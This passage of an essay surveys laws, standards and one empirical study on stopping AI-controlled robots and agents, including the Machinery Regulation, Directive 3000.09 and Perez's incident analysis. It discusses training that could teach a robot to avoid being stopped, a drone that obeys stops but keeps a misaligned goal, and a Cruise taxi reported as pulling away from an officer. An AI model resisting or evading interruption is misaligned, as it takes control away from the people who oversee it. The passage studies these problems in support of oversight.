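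The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots. Its rules for autonomous mobile machinery cover machines that move around and keep themselves safe without an operator's constant attention. Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link that sends a supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor may use this link only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is working, directly or on a screen. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function isn't active. This largely settles what a wheeled warehouse robot has to do when the link fails, which is to stop. The regulation excludes aircraft, so it doesn't cover the delivery drone.

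### Weapons and humanoids

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. In the United States, the main document on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a department policy rather than a statute, reissued in January 2023. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

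The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But it doesn't require every autonomous weapon to keep a link through which a person could call off an attack at any moment. Only one class, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, must by definition allow this. A weapon out of radio contact can comply by staying within limits that people set before launch.

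China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026 and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. Stan (2026) explains in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the draft would require a switch that turns off the robot's emotional mode but leaves the robot running. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots, obtain agreement before intimate contact, and carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace incidents to whoever is responsible. None of the requirements Stan lists covers physically stopping the robot. Such a rule may appear in one of the eight other standards the ministry proposed at the same time, which cover areas including electrical and mechanical safety.

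Two days earlier, China's science ministry had issued ethics guidelines that do cover stopping a robot. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operations. As research and development guidelines, they carry less force than a mandatory standard.

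The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is expert guidance with no legal force. Under its interruptibility principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does. Developers should build a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off, and deployers should decide how serious a problem must be to trigger each one. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects. That last duty is easier to meet for software agents than for robots. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo a fall after a robot has dropped a patient, so a robot's operator depends more on stopping it in time.

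### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use. The survey leaves out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as driving, and it includes neither the Machinery Regulation nor Directive 3000.09, so the count understates how much law there is on stopping robots.

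Perez also studied what stopped AI systems that had caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. When their answers differed, Perez decided the case or applied rules written in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents. In 972 of those, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Institutions such as companies, regulators and courts stopped the system in 209 of the other 241, and a technical cut-off inside the system did so in only 32.

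The 80 per cent does not measure how often stop buttons fail. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. A collision takes a second or two, so hardly anything that happens afterwards could count. The database also misses most successful stops, because there is usually no incident to report when someone stops a robot before it hurts anybody.

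Coding errors matter less to this figure. In about 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. In the 677 incidents that they coded identically throughout, the share without a stop was 82.6 per cent. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. Most of the 24 were chosen from the harder and more serious incidents.

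The results on what was missing are less certain, since the models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents. Perez concluded that in 632 of the incidents without a stop, one had been possible but something it required was missing. Usually this was legal authority, as when a court had no established way to suspend a biased risk score. In 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm, it was technology. But 18 of those 51 cases involved chatbots, many of whose users had harmed themselves or followed bad medical advice. Another 15 involved vehicles, and only nine involved robots. Perez had not planned this comparison, and there is no measure of how consistently the two models distinguished technical gaps from legal ones. The pattern still holds among autonomous systems that caused physical harm, where 22 of the gaps were technical and two were legal.

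Perez classes the mall collision as a technical gap, along with a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky. The mall robot presumably had an off switch, and a Tesla's driver can always brake, but neither machine could detect the hazard in time to stop. If these cases are typical, robots lack a way to detect danger more often than they lack an off switch.

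### What an interruptible robot needs

A maker that promises an interruptible robot therefore has to give the stop signal a path that the policy can't affect. A recital to the AI Act, which explains the law but creates no duty, calls for built-in constraints that a system can't override. The maker has to check every part between the stop button and the motors. For example, if the stop signal waits in the same queue as the camera images, it may arrive late when the policy is busiest.

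The maker also has to define a safe state for each body and task, and check what that state depends on. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, so it also relied on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, a humanoid that stands still by balancing could fall if someone shuts it down.

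Somebody with authority to stop the robot must notice the danger in time. Suppose that one dispatcher watches 20 drones by looking at each camera feed for 3 seconds in turn, so that every drone comes up once a minute. If a drone drifts towards a crane for 10 seconds before hitting it, the chance that the dispatcher sees any of the drift is

$$\frac{10+3}{60}\approx 0.22.$$

The Machinery Regulation presumably requires alerts because they can help, but people can misread them. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, but the alarms were linked to a gas release that killed four workers. People also hesitate to act when they know the rule. Perez cites a study in which pilots broke off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although required to break off all of them.

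If a robot learns at work, its training must not teach it to avoid being stopped, the problem that safe interruptibility addresses. None of the rules described here explicitly requires this. The closest is Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers systems that keep learning in use, as Bengio and colleagues note. It requires measures against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later operation. This requirement was written mainly to address biased outputs, and a maker could comply without considering what a robot learns from being stopped.

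Rules on interruption also have to cover restarting. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The regulation doesn't require anyone to find out why the machine had to stop. Aviation regulators are stricter. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, it still required specified corrections to each aircraft before that aircraft could fly. Perez found no AI instrument that establishes who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence.

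### An interruptible drone with a bad goal

Suppose the delivery company has done all of this. Its stop signal goes directly to the autopilot, which lands the drone at the nearest of several clear sites. One dispatcher watches each flight and reacts within a second. The training procedure prevents interruptions from changing what the drone learns, and an engineer inspects every stopped drone before it flies again.

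The delivery drone's policy, which was trained only on flights with a fixed address, does not respond when a customer asks mid-flight for her parcel to go to her office. The drone also flies low over people's roofs on every job. The dispatcher can stop it every time, and the engineer finds nothing broken and releases it. The drone meets every condition for being interruptible, yet it does not follow new commands and keeps a goal that the residents object to.

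The drone would fail the Singapore Consensus's broader test because its operator can't redirect it. But a version that flew to new addresses on command and still passed over roofs might pass the test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the controls they describe do not address agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals.

The Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring that people can overwrite a goal. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour, people must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. This would help with a warehouse robot that had learned to take unsafe shortcuts near people. It wouldn't cover a goal that is unwelcome but safe, and engineers would still have to find a correction that works.

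### Who may stop a robot

Article 14 gives the stop to overseers the deployer has chosen. The Machinery Regulation gives the remote controls to a supervisor, and Directive 3000.09 refers to commanders and operators. A passer-by who sees a robot roll onto a child's foot has none of these roles. The Machinery Regulation partly makes up for this by also requiring most machines to have emergency stop devices that are easy to see and quick to reach, which anyone nearby can press.

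With older technologies, how much power bystanders have to stop a machine depends on how dangerous stopping is. Anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency, because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if it is used at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may continue to a place where people can get out safely. An abrupt shutdown at an oil refinery can cause an explosion or a leak, so California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one.

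A small warehouse robot resembles the escalator, so everyone nearby should be able to stop it. A humanoid carrying a patient is more like the train. If a bystander presses the stop button, it should probably lower the patient first rather than freeze or switch off. For a robot partway through heart surgery, the refinery rule seems best.

Giving everyone a stop button doesn't ensure that somebody will press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Publicity may also encourage misuse, which is why Washington's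 transit authority at first didn't advertise its escalator buttons. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in one year.

The owner, a bystander and the police may want different things from the same robot. Suppose a delivery robot bumps into a pushchair on a narrow pavement and a bystander presses its stop button. The owner wants it to finish its round, while a police officer wants it out of the way so that an ambulance crew can get past. The bystander's stop should take priority over the owner's wishes until someone responsible has checked the robot, because an unwise restart could injure a child, which is worse than delaying a few parcels. Moving the robot for the officer requires a command or an override, and the stop is an obstacle to that. The maker could let people release the brakes and push the robot aside without restarting its policy, which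 would satisfy the officer and keep the stop in force.

No instrument in Perez's survey gives a full order of priority for such cases. Of those surveyed, South Korea's law on intelligent information systems gives officials the most say. The head of any central government agency can ask a provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the provider or user must comply unless they have good cause not to. Because this power belongs to agency heads, it is of little use to a police officer on the street.

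In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled away from an officer who had stopped it. Perez counts this as one of only two incidents in the collection in which a system resisted being stopped. Cruise said at the time that the car had moved on to a safer place to pull over. If so, its designers had decided in advance that their judgment about where a stopped car should be would override the officer's, and the car wasn't protecting itself or its journey.

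For equipment that AI agents control, Perez recommends a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. A maker can provide this stop and still reserve new commands, restarts and retraining for people who can prove their authority. A machine that obeyed anyone would be unsafe, because the people around it would depend on the good intentions of whoever gave it the latest order.
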